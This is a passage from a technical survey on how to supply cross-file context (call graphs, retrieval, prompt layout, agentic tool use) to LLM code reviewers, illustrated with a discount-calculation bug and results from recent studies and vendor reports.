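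Since each method finds things that the other misses, many systems combine them. Liu and colleagues' code generator follows calls through its partial graph, then separately embeds the target function's signature and adds the most similar functions in the repository. CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, analyses dependencies between files and also reads past pull requests. Sourcegraph's *Lessons from building AI coding assistants* describes drawing on many sources at once, within fixed limits on time and tokens. GitLab has extended its graph, now called Orbit, to include issues and merge requests (its name for pull requests) alongside definitions and calls. A single query could in principle start from a changed function and find both its callers and earlier changes in the same project.

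## Fitting the retrieved code into the prompt

A context builder that combines a code graph, slices and text search usually finds more code than its token budget allows. It then has to filter, compress, order and label the results. Any of these steps can lose a retrieved line that exposes a fault.

### A token budget for forty callers

Suppose again that discount has forty callers, of which thirty-nine display the rate and one, in checkout.py, computes a bill. The context builder has 2,000 tokens for callers. The assumed lengths are 21 lines per caller, 10 tokens per line, 15 tokens for a signature, 25 for a summary, and 15 more for a label with the file name and line numbers. The caller length is realistic for Python. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 21.33 lines per caller in a benchmark drawn from open-source projects.

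| Form of each caller | Tokens each, with label | Tokens for all forty | Callers that fit | What the reviewer model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full body | 225 | 9,000 | 8 | 32 callers |
| The call and three lines on either side | 85 | 3,400 | 23 | 17 callers, and any code further from the call |
| Signature only | 30 | 1,200 | 40 | How each caller uses the rate |
| One-line summary | 40 | 1,600 | 40 | Whatever the summary omits |

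If the builder picked callers at random, the billing caller would have a 20 percent chance of appearing among the full bodies and a 57.5 percent chance among the seven-line extracts. An extract would be enough here because the subtraction is on the same line as the call, but not if checkout.py stored the rate in a variable and used it thirty lines later.

Signatures fit easily, but a line such as "def checkout(user, price)" doesn't show that the function subtracts the rate from 1. A summary could reveal the fault if it included that detail, as in "Subtracts the discount from 1, so it needs a fraction". "Works out the total and charges the customer" would also be accurate, but it wouldn't help the reviewer find the fault. A model also has to read all forty bodies, or 8,400 tokens, to write the summaries, so the method saves money only if the builder keeps them for later reviews or uses a cheaper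 model to write them.

The builder can also combine signatures with extracts, since forty signatures leave 800 tokens, enough for nine extracts. A better filter might group the callers by what they do with the result. Liu and colleagues did this when designing tests for their benchmark, grouping callers that read the same field of a returned value, for example, or handled the same error. They observe that callers within a project tend to use a function in only a few ways. The forty callers of discount would form two groups, display and calculation, and one extract from each would take 170 tokens in total. The grouping has to be right, though, because a billing caller misfiled under "display" would be left out of the prompt.

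### How much of a caller a model needs

The same benchmark tests the compressed forms, though in code generation rather than review. The model had to write a missing Python function from its signature, its description and some code from one caller. Liu and colleagues used CallerGen, a half-billion-parameter model they had trained on functions paired with whole callers. They measured the share of tasks in which a single attempt passed every test. CallerEval is their own benchmark of 263 tasks, and CoderEval is an older one with 230.

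| Caller code in the prompt | CallerEval | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.92% | 16.83% |
| Caller's signature | 13.99% | 15.74% |
| The call alone | 17.90% | 17.04% |
| The call and the uses of its result | 19.13% | 18.87% |
| The call and the conditions, loops or error handling around it | 21.56% | 19.65% |
| Whole caller | 22.81% | 23.65% |
| Unrelated code of similar length | 11.86% | 17.74% |

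Adding the caller's signature changed the result by less than one task on CallerEval and slightly lowered the score on CoderEval. These results are plausible because a caller's signature describes what the caller receives, not what it expects from the function it calls. A callee's signature is more informative because it at least lists the arguments the changed code must supply.

The ranking of the other forms is less certain. When Liu and colleagues found no conditions, loops or error handling connected with a call, they used the original caller code. This happened in about 60 percent of the CoderEval examples, so the control-structure row is partly a second test of whole callers. They also made up a minimal call for each of the 66 CoderEval functions that had no real caller. CallerGen was trained on whole callers, so it may also have handled fragments worse than a general model would.

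Unrelated code lowered the score on CallerEval but raised it by about two tasks on CoderEval, so irrelevant text was not consistently harmful. Even a relevant caller can fail to help a weak model. Adding one lowered the CallerEval score of a general Qwen model of the same size from 9.13 to 6.16 percent, but raised the score of GPT-5.2-Codex, a much stronger model, from 24.55 to 32.55 percent.

Adding more callers to the prompt improved CallerGen's results only slightly. Its score on CallerEval rose from 22.81 percent with one caller to 23.98 percent with three, then fell to 23.65 percent with all of them. This fits the observation that most callers repeat the same few uses. But an average score is a poor guide to the discount change, where one of the forty callers is essential and the rest are redundant.

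### Letting a model profile and select the context

A language model can do the filtering and compressing together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, tested this on vulnerability detection in C and C++. Their system, CPRVul, has to decide whether a function is vulnerable. It prepares the context in four steps:

1. It builds a code property graph of the repository and extracts the function's callers, its callees and the global variables it uses.
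2. GPT-4.1 writes a short security profile of each item. A caller's profile records where its data comes from, whether the caller has cleaned that data, and how it uses the function's return value. A callee's profile gives a risk level and a reason, such as copying memory without checking bounds. A global variable's profile describes its role and its effect on security.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the profiles alongside the function and scores each item's relevance.
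4. The system keeps the highest-scoring items that fit in the detector's context window.

Li and colleagues applied the extraction to 23,904 functions from 883 repositories and obtained 19,858 callers, 187,170 callees and 132,633 global variables. That is about 14 items per function, each needing its own profile. Callers, the kind of context that would have exposed the discount bug, were the scarcest, with fewer than one per function.

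The detector is a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 or 32 billion parameters. To train it, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain why each training function was vulnerable or safe. They gave GPT-4.1 the fix, the commit message and the public description of the vulnerability, so it was explaining a known answer. The Qwen model learned to produce such an explanation followed by a verdict. During testing, it received only the function and the selected context.

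Li and colleagues also gave raw context and selected profiles to CodeBERT and UniXcoder, two older and smaller code models trained to output only a verdict. The table shows accuracy on three data sets, each with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model and input | PrimeVul | TitanVul | CleanVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, function only | 53.21 | 54.41 | 55.67 |
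| CodeBERT, raw context | 52.51 | 53.92 | 52.47 |
| CodeBERT, selected profiles | 52.11 | 52.86 | 52.60 |
| UniXcoder, function only | 56.65 | 63.68 | 58.24 |
| UniXcoder, raw context | 54.22 | 62.87 | 55.22 |
| UniXcoder, selected profiles | 55.26 | 62.88 | 54.75 |
| Qwen 32B, full system | 67.78 | 73.76 | 64.94 |
| Qwen 32B, without profiling and selection | 65.42 | 72.20 | 62.52 |
| Qwen 32B, without reasoning training | 52.54 | 52.38 | 52.41 |

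Adding raw context to the function lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, and so did adding selected profiles. Profiles did better than raw context in three cases and worse in three, so careful selection did not solve the problem for the older models. Their input limit may be part of the reason, since the function and its context had to share 1,024 tokens and a long function would have left almost no room for context.

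Training on explanations made the largest difference, adding 12.5 to 21.4 points to the Qwen model's accuracy. Profiling and selection added 1.6 to 2.4 points. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the version without profiling received raw context or none, so that gain could come from compressing the context or from having any at all. On PrimeVul, profiling raised precision from 62.87 to 67.62 percent but lowered recall from 75.31 to 68.23 percent, so a team that worries more about missed faults than false alarms might not want it.

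The full system scored 6.7 to 11.1 points higher than UniXcoder given only the function, and Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the combination of selected context and reasoning. But the comparison also replaces a small classifier with a 32-billion-parameter model. Their results by fault type have the same problem. Accuracy on access-control faults in PrimeVul rose from 52.08 to 79.17 percent, which makes sense if the permission check is in a caller, but there were only 48 such functions and the larger model may account for much of the rise. Accuracy on faults where memory is freed twice fell from 68.97 to 62.07 percent in TitanVul, perhaps because a short profile doesn't record the order of events.

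Most code reviewers use a general model not trained on such explanations. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a detector with the function alone, and it scored about 52 percent, but they did not report its score with raw or selected context. Their results are therefore good evidence that training helps a model use context, but weak evidence that profiles would improve an ordinary reviewer's prompt. A profile for code review would also need different fields. A security profile of checkout.py might record that the price came from a trusted source, whereas the reviewer needs to know that the code requires a fraction.

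### Writing the changed function into its callers

A context builder can also combine a function with its caller instead of listing them separately. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *In Line with Context*, did this for code generation. A model first drafts the missing function, and their system, InlineCoder, then copies the draft into each caller:

1. Replace the function's parameter names with the arguments in the call.
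2. Turn each return statement into an assignment to a variable named result.
3. Make the caller use result where it used the function's return value.
4. Put the rewritten body into the caller in place of the call.

In code review the function already exists, so the builder needs no draft. Applied to the discount change, the steps give:

```python
# checkout.py, with the new discount() written in
result = load_rate(user)
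total = price * (1 - result)
charge(total)
```

If the builder did the same to load_rate, the first line would become "result = db.get(user).percent", with the comment "15 for 15 percent" beside it. The bug's cause and effect would then be on neighbouring lines.

Hu and colleagues evaluated the method with DeepSeek-V3 on 1,825 Python functions. The full system's code was on average 70.50 percent similar to the original, measured by character edits. Similarity was 65.95 percent when the prompt listed the callers without inlining the draft and 65.12 percent with no callers, so listing the callers alone helped very little. GPT-5.2-Codex, by contrast, gained eight points from a listed caller, but the two studies used different measures. Hu and colleagues chose not to run tests on the generated code because the results varied too much between runs. A function can differ greatly from the original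 and still be correct, so the higher similarity from inlining may not mean that more of the code works.

The published steps also have a weakness that matters more for review. Suppose discount began with "if user.suspended: return 0" and then returned the loaded rate. After step 2 both returns are assignments, and the second overwrites the first. The prompt would then contain a bug that the real program doesn't have. A context builder would need to handle early returns separately, or inline only functions with a single return at the end. It should also include the original caller, as Hu and colleagues do, because a review comment has to refer to a line that exists.

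### Position and distraction

The order of the blocks matters because models don't use all parts of a long prompt equally well. Nelson Liu and colleagues popularized this in 2023 as the "lost in the middle" effect. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), the models Liu's team tested answered questions about a set of documents best when the relevant one was at the start or end of the input. The effect doesn't extend to everything in a prompt. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's place in a list of ten and whether models obeyed it.

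For code, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested finding a function separately from understanding it in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They placed one Python function at each of 11 positions among 20 to 80 unrelated ones, about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in total. Models had to copy the function out in one task and predict its output in another, called SemTrace. A SemTrace function fills a list by adding arbitrary numbers to its input or subtracting them from it, so a model can't guess the answer from familiar code. For an input of 81, lines such as "arr[0] = x - 43" and "arr[1] = x + 88" give 38 and 169.

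The stronger models could copy the function from almost anywhere in the prompt, with a median loss of 2.39 percent of their best accuracy. On SemTrace, the median loss was 92.73 percent as the function approached the middle of the prompt. Their median accuracy on that task was 86.19 percent without the unrelated code, so they could usually do the arithmetic. On an older benchmark with more recognisable functions, the loss was 53.36 percent. These results support Du and colleagues' concern that a model can find the evidence in a long prompt and still fail to use it. But the models, which include GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, are old, and a current model that reasons step by step could copy out the relevant lines before using them.

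Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, placed 15 vulnerable pieces of code at different positions in files of up to 25,000 characters and asked six models, including GPT-4o, to find the faulty line. The models did worst when the fault was near the end of the larger files, and their wrong answers clustered in the first 6,000 characters. The tasks may explain why Štorek and colleagues found a different pattern. They told the model which function to run and put the question both before and after the code, while the models in this study had to search the whole file for a fault.

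More recent models also have trouble with long inputs, wherever in the input the evidence lies. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) asked 22 models to find mismatches between scientific papers and their code. The median length of a paper and its code together was 56,903 tokens. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, detected only 46.7 percent of the real-world mismatches. *SciCoQA* reports that models struggled particularly with long inputs. They also struggled when the paper left out something that the code did, so length was not the only cause of the misses.

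The results on position favour putting the most important code near the beginning. In CPRVul, placing a function's context after it rather than before it raised accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points, about as much as profiling and selection contributed. For the discount change, a sensible order would be the diff, the billing caller, load_rate and the definition of Rate, followed by less important code. Repeating the review question at the end adds few tokens and guards against the model failing to address it.

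Putting the code in a better order can't offset the effect of every irrelevant block, and in Kumar's review benchmark even 500 added tokens were associated with lower scores. Another remedy is to split the code across several prompts. When Sovrano and colleagues divided files into smaller chunks and checked each one separately, recall rose by an average of 37 percent compared with checking whole files. Precision fell because the models had many more harmless chunks in which to report a fault. A reviewer could similarly examine the diff with a few callers at a time, but this would add the cost of repeating the diff in every prompt and, like pooling runs with and without context, produce more comments to sort.

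### Marking the change and labelling the rest

The prompt has to mark which lines the author changed, or the reviewer model may criticise old code. A plain diff marks them but omits most of the surrounding function. The builder can instead print the whole function as a diff, with the unchanged lines unmarked. Printing the complete old and new versions makes each easier to read, but it takes about twice as many tokens and the model has to find the differences itself. Line numbers from the new file help the model attach its comment to the right place.

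Code from elsewhere needs a label that explains its connection to the change. Sun and colleagues' builder does this by printing the query that found each block. A prompt for the discount change could look like this:

```text
CHANGED FUNCTION: discounts.py
  def discount(user) -> Rate:
-     return load_rate(user) / 100
+     return load_rate(user)

CALLS discount: checkout.py, unchanged
  total = price * (1 - discount(user))
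  charge(total)

CALLED BY discount: rates.py, unchanged
  def load_rate(user):
      return db.get(user).percent    # 15 for 15 percent

TYPE RETURNED BY discount: money.py, unchanged
  Rate = float    # a fraction from 0 to 1

OMITTED: 39 other callers of discount
```

The last line marks the view as incomplete, so the model has less reason to conclude that nothing else uses the function. Before labeling code "unchanged", the builder has to check the whole pull request. If the author also edited checkout.py to divide by 100, an extract from the old version would lead the model to report a bug that the author had already fixed.

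Labels should state how the context builder found the code, not how valuable it is. Hu and colleagues' InlineCoder introduces callees in its prompt as "useful downstream functions", but it selects functions whose names contain the guessed name. A search for "rate" would also return "generate_report", which the prompt would then present as useful. InlineCoder presents the draft more carefully, adding a note on how far to trust it based on how predictable its text is to a language model. Removing that note lowered similarity to the original code from 70.50 to 67.79 percent. A context builder could add a similar warning to any caller it matched only by name.

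Keeping the labelled blocks separate from the changed function also seems wise. When Li and colleagues inserted the context into the function as comments, accuracy was 1.5 to 3.2 points lower than when they placed it after the function. In a review, the model could also mistake inserted comments for the author's own and recommend removing them.

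## Reviewers that fetch their own context with tools

An agentic reviewer fetches code with tools during the review, instead of relying on what a context builder chose in advance. OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic and Cloudflare run such reviewers.

### From a suspicion to a comment

An agentic reviewer works in a loop:

1. Read the diff.
2. Identify something that could be wrong and the evidence that would settle it.
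3. Call a tool to get that evidence. The tool might search the repository, read a file, list a function's callers or run a test.
4. Read the result and decide whether the fault now looks more or less likely.
5. Report the fault, drop it, or return to step 3 for more evidence.

On the discount change, a good review could go like this:

| Tool call | Result | What the model can conclude |
|---|---|---|
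| None yet, only the diff | The division by 100 is gone | The function may now return a percentage |
| Search for load_rate | "15 for 15 percent" in rates.py | It does return 15, perhaps on purpose |
| Read money.py | A Rate is a fraction from 0 to 1 | The value breaks the definition, unless the comment is out of date |
| List the callers of discount | price * (1 - discount(user)) in checkout.py | The bill will be wrong |
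| Run the calculation for a price of 100 | −1400 | The fault is real and serious, so report it |

If load_rate had returned 0.15, the first search would have shown that the change was a fix, and the model could have ruled out the suspected problem.

*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer built at Alibaba that strictly limits this loop. It starts one agent for each changed file and gives it six tools: read a file, find a file by name, search for text, read the diff of another changed file, submit a comment, and finish. Each file read returns at most 500 lines, each text search returns at most 100 matches, and the agent has to stop after 30 rounds. If the conversation fills 80 percent of the model's input limit, the software replaces the middle of it with a summary, which could easily leave out a detail such as the 15.

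### Compared with a fixed context builder

An agentic reviewer usually uses more tokens, because the software has to send the whole conversation again with every call to the model. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds a tokens, a review with n model calls uses this many input tokens:

nP + a × n(n − 1) / 2

With a first prompt of 3,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens per result, 6 calls use 33,000 tokens (18,000 for the prompt and 15,000 for the results), and 30 calls use 525,000. A context builder that put the same code as the 6-call review into one prompt would use 8,000. Caching removes most of this difference. If rereading a token costs a tenth of the normal price, the 6-call review costs as much as 10,500 new tokens. An agent can also be cheaper than a context builder, since it may fetch nothing for a harmless change.

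Token use also depends on the code around the change. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues ran four reviewing agents and one fixing agent on 465 pull requests written by coding agents. They compared token use with CodeHealth, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to maintain. For the same number of changed lines, each extra point was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 percent fewer tokens, depending on the model. The agents took more turns on code with low scores but didn't write more comments about it. Adjusting for file size removed the association between CodeHealth and token use, so the extra tokens probably come from reading long files. One of the researchers works for the company that sells CodeHealth.

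A context builder is more repeatable than an agent because it supplies the same code every time it sees the same commit. An agent might look up load_rate on one run and not on the next, so a second review of unchanged code can reach a different verdict. Li and colleagues tried to reduce this variation by using fixed rules to choose the files and the review criteria, and by not giving the agent an unrestricted command line. These measures should help, but Li and colleagues don't report how much the reviews still vary from run to run.

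The more serious problem is that the model may never make a necessary search when a change looks as harmless as the one to discount. It may also search but stop too soon, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Xu's test. A context builder that always fetched callers would include checkout.py in either case.

The two approaches can be combined. A context builder could supply the definition of every function called on the changed lines, along with the callers of the changed function, and the model could use tools to fetch anything else. For the discount change, the supplied code would add a few hundred tokens to the prompt, and the review would no longer depend on whether the model fetches that code itself.

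### Restricted tools against general coding agents

Li and colleagues compared their reviewer with the review commands built into two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The test used the 200 pull requests and 1,505 known issues in AACR-Bench, with a language model judging whether a comment matched an issue. These are the results for three of the six models they tried:

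| Model | Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 33.90 | 20.00 | 25.10 | 385,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 7.23 | 28.90 | 11.57 | 5,664,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 37.80 | 11.70 | 17.90 | 352,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 15.93 | 12.70 | 14.13 | 2,062,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 32.10 | 15.50 | 21.00 | 422,000 |
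| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.82 | 4.92 | 8.36 | 525,000 |

OpenCodeReview had a higher F1 than Claude Code with every model, but Claude Code had higher recall with all five models on which it ran, so the restricted tools did not help the reviewer find more faults. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code wrote about 30 comments per pull request, more than most programmers would read. The gap in F1 was much smaller with the newer Opus 4.8.

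The tools' contribution is hard to isolate because OpenCodeReview also reviews each file separately, follows detailed checklists, and has a final filter that removes any comment the diff contradicts. The filter receives only the diff, so it would keep both a correct comment about checkout.py and one based on a misreading of that file. Li and colleagues credit the filter for much of the precision, but they report no results without it. They were testing their own system, and several of them had also helped create AACR-Bench.

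### OpenAI's trained reviewer

OpenAI claims that tools improve both the precision and recall of its code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer, which the company trained as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. All of the results come from OpenAI, which sells the product.

Given only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important faults but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training for code review improved the results further. The post shows these comparisons in charts, and its text doesn't give the size of the gains.

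According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced software engineers rated the review comments for correctness and importance, using recent commits from popular open-source projects. But in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Even on familiar code, Trębacz had several times dismissed a comment and accepted it only after an hour of investigation. Some of the comments counted as false alarms in OpenAI's evaluation may therefore have been correct.

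The account separates the effect of training from that of tools, but not the effect of reading code from that of running it, because GPT-5 received both abilities together. For the discount change, reading three short files would be enough. Running code helps more when a fault depends on behaviour hard to work out from the text, such as how a library handles an empty list. A company that can't safely run code from a pull request therefore can't tell from OpenAI's results how much of the benefit of tools it would keep.

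Trębacz and colleagues accept slightly lower recall in return for higher precision, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage that a wrong one does. Since P(incorrect) is 1 − P(correct), a comment is worth making when:

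P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. For a fault that would take 600 minutes to clean up, the reviewer should comment if the chance of being right is above 30 / 620, or about 5 percent. For one that would take 40 minutes, the threshold is 30 / 60, or 50 percent. For a typo that would take 5 minutes, it is 30 / 25, or 120 percent, so the reviewer should say nothing even if the typo is certain to be real. Cross-unit context affects both the chance of being right and the threshold. The line in checkout.py makes the discount fault more likely to be real and shows that it affects customers' bills.

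OpenAI reports these figures from actual use:

- Authors within the company changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments.
- The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Of those comments, 46 percent led to a change, compared with 53 percent of comments on pull requests written by people.
- By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and over 80 percent of reactions to its comments were positive.

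Programmers evidently find many of the comments worth acting on. But none of these figures has a control group whose reviewer saw only the diff, so we can't tell from them how much repository access contributed. People who react to a comment may also differ from those who ignore it.

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. Even with a small budget, it found a large share of the known serious faults, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. When they cut the budget, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The faults in this test came from an earlier review model's comments, which people had confirmed. The test therefore leaves out faults that such models tend to miss, including those that can only be found with a search the models don't run.

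### Giving the same agent different views of the code

An agent with ordinary file and search tools has to work out how the parts of a repository fit together. *How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a ready-made map would help. In all six conditions, the agent was Claude Code running the small model Haiku 4.5 at a low effort setting, and it could read files, search text and run commands. In five of the conditions, it could also query a map of the repository: a syntax tree, a call graph, a dependency map of which files import which, documentation (comments and signatures, searchable as text), or a hybrid of all four.

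A query first finds names or text that match the agent's search terms. For every map except the documentation map, the query then follows the map's edges to nearby code and returns the highest-ranked source.

The four tasks were to find the faulty file from a Linux bug report, fix a reported problem in code, patch a security hole, and write a test that reproduced a bug. None of them was code review. The table gives the success rate, followed by the change in token use compared with the agent without a map. For fault finding, success means the right file was among the agent's first ten guesses.

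| View | Fault finding (152 tasks) | Repair (253 tasks) | Security patching (166 tasks) | Test writing (161 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 71.7% | 49.0% | 28.9% | 44.7% |
| Syntax tree | 75.7% (−25%) | 50.6% (−21%) | 25.3% (−4%) | 45.3% (+6%) |
| Call graph | 77.0% (−32%) | 46.2% (−26%) | 34.3% (−10%) | 37.9% (+1%) |
| Dependency map | 75.7% (−38%) | 49.4% (−23%) | 31.9% (−5%) | 42.9% (+6%) |
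| Documentation | 77.0% (−34%) | 44.3% (−19%) | 31.3% (+2%) | 47.2% (+9%) |
| Hybrid | 82.9% (−39%) | 50.6% (−17%) | 29.5% (−4%) | 47.8% (+12%) |

The maps helped most when the code was hard to find. On repair tasks, they saved tokens but hardly changed the success rate, because the agent often found the right file and then wrote the wrong fix. They reduced the average repair time from 269 seconds to between 194 and 209, but increased the average time for a security patch from 66 seconds to between 136 and 290.

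Two Linux bugs show that a call graph can help or mislead an agent. In the first, copying files to a network drive froze the system, and the fault was two layers below the file code, in the client that sends remote requests. The call graph led the agent there, while an agent without the graph took 42 actions and still missed it. In the second, a WiFi card hung when the computer went to sleep. The card's driver did not load firmware through a direct call, so the agent followed the graph into unrelated code, while a plain keyword search ranked the correct file first.

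Sepidband and colleagues ran each task only once per view, so small differences could be due to chance. They also told the agent to use the map first, and on repair tasks their software required it to query the map once before reading any file. The results therefore combine the effect of the map with that of the instruction.

A reviewer starts from the changed lines and searches outwards for code that they affect. This most resembles the cases where the fault was in a caller or callee of a known function, so the call graph is a reasonable choice for review, but this experiment doesn't show how many more faults a reviewer would find with one. The maps were also less useful than ordinary search for finding every use of a name, which a reviewer needs to do whenever a function's signature changes.

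### When a code graph raises the cost

A second study found no savings from a similar tool. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, looked for wasted work in agents that repair code. One common form was rereading code the agent had already seen in full. It occurred in 64 to 92 percent of tasks, depending on the agent and model, and accounted for 5 to 11 percent of the cost. Claude Code often did this after sending a cheaper helper agent to explore, because the helper returned a summary and the main agent had to open the same files to see the code.

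A code graph should reduce this waste by returning complete functions straight away, but it did not clearly lower cost in any of eight comparisons by Hu and colleagues. They gave a graph tool called CodeGraph to Claude Code and to three versions of a simpler agent, each running a different model, and tested all four on two sets of repair tasks. Cost clearly rose in four comparisons, by 8.39 to 28.14 percent, and any reductions in the others were within the normal variation between runs. The share of tasks solved barely changed, except for a rise of 5.33 percentage points with one model on one set.

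In Claude Code, rereading fell by more than 75 percent, but the cost rose by 8.30 percent on one set of tasks and 12.19 percent on the other. Only the second increase clearly exceeded noise. Each graph query returned 8 to 17 times as many tokens as an ordinary lookup, so total token use stayed about the same. The agent also stopped using its cheaper helper and did all the work with the main model, whose tokens cost three times as much. In three of the comparisons with the simpler agent, the model added graph queries to its usual searches instead of replacing them.

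Differences between the experiments could explain why these results look inconsistent with the token savings that Sepidband and colleagues found on repair. They pushed their agent to use the map in place of browsing, and they counted tokens, not money. Hu and colleagues let the agents decide how to use the tool. The studies suggest that a graph tool should return short extracts and that the agent needs instructions on when to use it.

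Instructions alone worked better than the graph. Hu and colleagues wrote seven general rules, such as stating a specific hypothesis before fetching code and reusing code already in the conversation. The rules clearly reduced costs in six of the eight comparisons, by 7.88 to 41.73 percent. The task was still repair, not review, but a reviewer could follow the same rules because the review loop already begins with a suspected fault.

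### Cloudflare's system

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) is an unusually detailed description of a reviewer in daily use. The company first tried several existing review tools but found them too inflexible. It then put the diff into a simple prompt, but the model invented syntax errors and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. Reading the whole function might have prevented the second mistake.

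The current system runs up to seven specialised agents, which cover matters such as security, performance and documentation. Each agent receives:

- instructions for its own subject, including what not to report, and a set of shared rules
- the location of a folder with one patch file per changed file, so that it can read only the relevant ones
- a shared file describing the merge request
- tools for reading source files and searching the repository

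A coordinating agent then merges the findings, removes duplicates and drops speculative comments. It checks uncertain findings against the source code. The published design has no step that always fetches callers or queries a code graph, so the agents see checkout.py only if one of them searches for it.

The size of the diff determines how many agents run. A change of at most 10 lines in at most 20 files counts as trivial, unless a file path suggests that the code concerns security. The discount change adds one line and removes one, so it would get a single general reviewer and a coordinator running on a cheaper model. That reviewer could still search for callers, but line count is a poor measure of risk when one function can have 40 callers. A code graph could supply the number of callers before the system chose its agents.

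Between 10 March and 9 April 2026 the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Reviews cost $1.19 on average, with trivial changes averaging $0.20 and full reviews $1.68. Because programmers often push further changes, each merge request was reviewed an average of 2.7 times, for a total of about $3.25. Caching reduced the cost, since 85.7 percent of input tokens came from the cache.

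The agents reported 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review, but Cloudflare doesn't report their precision or recall. Programmers used an emergency override on only 0.6 percent of merge requests. This low rate is only weak evidence of accuracy, because the system approves most changes and programmers can ignore a wrong comment without using the override. Cloudflare also says that the reviewer can flag a change to an interface between systems but can't verify that every system using it has been updated.

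### Figures from GitHub and Anthropic

GitHub moved its Copilot reviewer to tool calling in March 2026, according to its *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* credits the new design with an initial 8.1 percent increase in positive feedback. Separately, a stronger reasoning model raised positive feedback by 6 percent and made reviews 16 percent slower, a trade-off GitHub considered worthwhile. Positive feedback measures what programmers think of the comments they receive, so it can't reveal faults that the reviewer missed.

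Anthropic's reviewer spends much longer on each change, averaging about 20 minutes according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. InfoQ (2026) reports a cost of $15 to $25 per pull request. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, and a further step checks their findings against how the code behaves, according to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*. In internal use, the reviewer found issues in 84 percent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31 percent of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1 percent of findings as incorrect, though they may not have marked every wrong one. Anthropic also describes a one-line change to a live service, the same kind of change as the one to discount, that looked routine enough for quick approval until the reviewer flagged it. One example can't show how often that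 happens.

Evidence from outside these companies is less encouraging. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) summarises a study of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, and reports that agent involvement was associated with faster decisions in some projects but not with better reviews. Projects that adopt agents may differ from others in many ways, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from giving a reviewer better access to the code.

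## What review benchmarks show when context is added

Companies seldom report how their reviewers would have done with less code to read. Researchers can measure this by giving one model the same benchmark pull requests several times and changing only the context. Three public benchmarks have published such comparisons, and the results suggest that extra code makes little difference or does harm, but two of them do not fully support that conclusion. One results table appears to have its rows in the wrong order, and another study supplied the old version of the changed functions.

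### Adding similar code on AACR-Bench

AACR-Bench covers 200 pull requests from 50 popular repositories in ten languages. Of its 1,505 known issues, 391 come from human review threads and 1,114 from comments that language models wrote and engineers confirmed. The engineers judged that a reviewer would need only the diff to raise 754 of the issues, the rest of the file for 518, and other files or the pull request's description for 233.

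Zhang and colleagues tested five models under four conditions. In the "no context" condition, a model read one hunk at a time, along with the pull request's title and description. Two other conditions added three pieces of code from the repository, chosen by BM25 in one and by an embedding model in the other. In the fourth, each model ran as an agent inside Claude Code and chose what to read. A comment counted as a match only if a separate language model judged that it described a known issue and it overlapped that issue's lines.

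The BM25 scores that Zhang and colleagues reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 probably belong to other models. As reported, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 fell 31 percent with BM25, from 14.46 to 9.98, while DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 9.71 to 15.59. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no single retrieval method suits all models.

The paper also gives recall separately for the issues that need the diff, the file and the repository, so a reader can recalculate the totals. For Claude with BM25:

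(754 × 46.68 + 518 × 41.31 + 233 × 38.63) / 1,505 = 43.59

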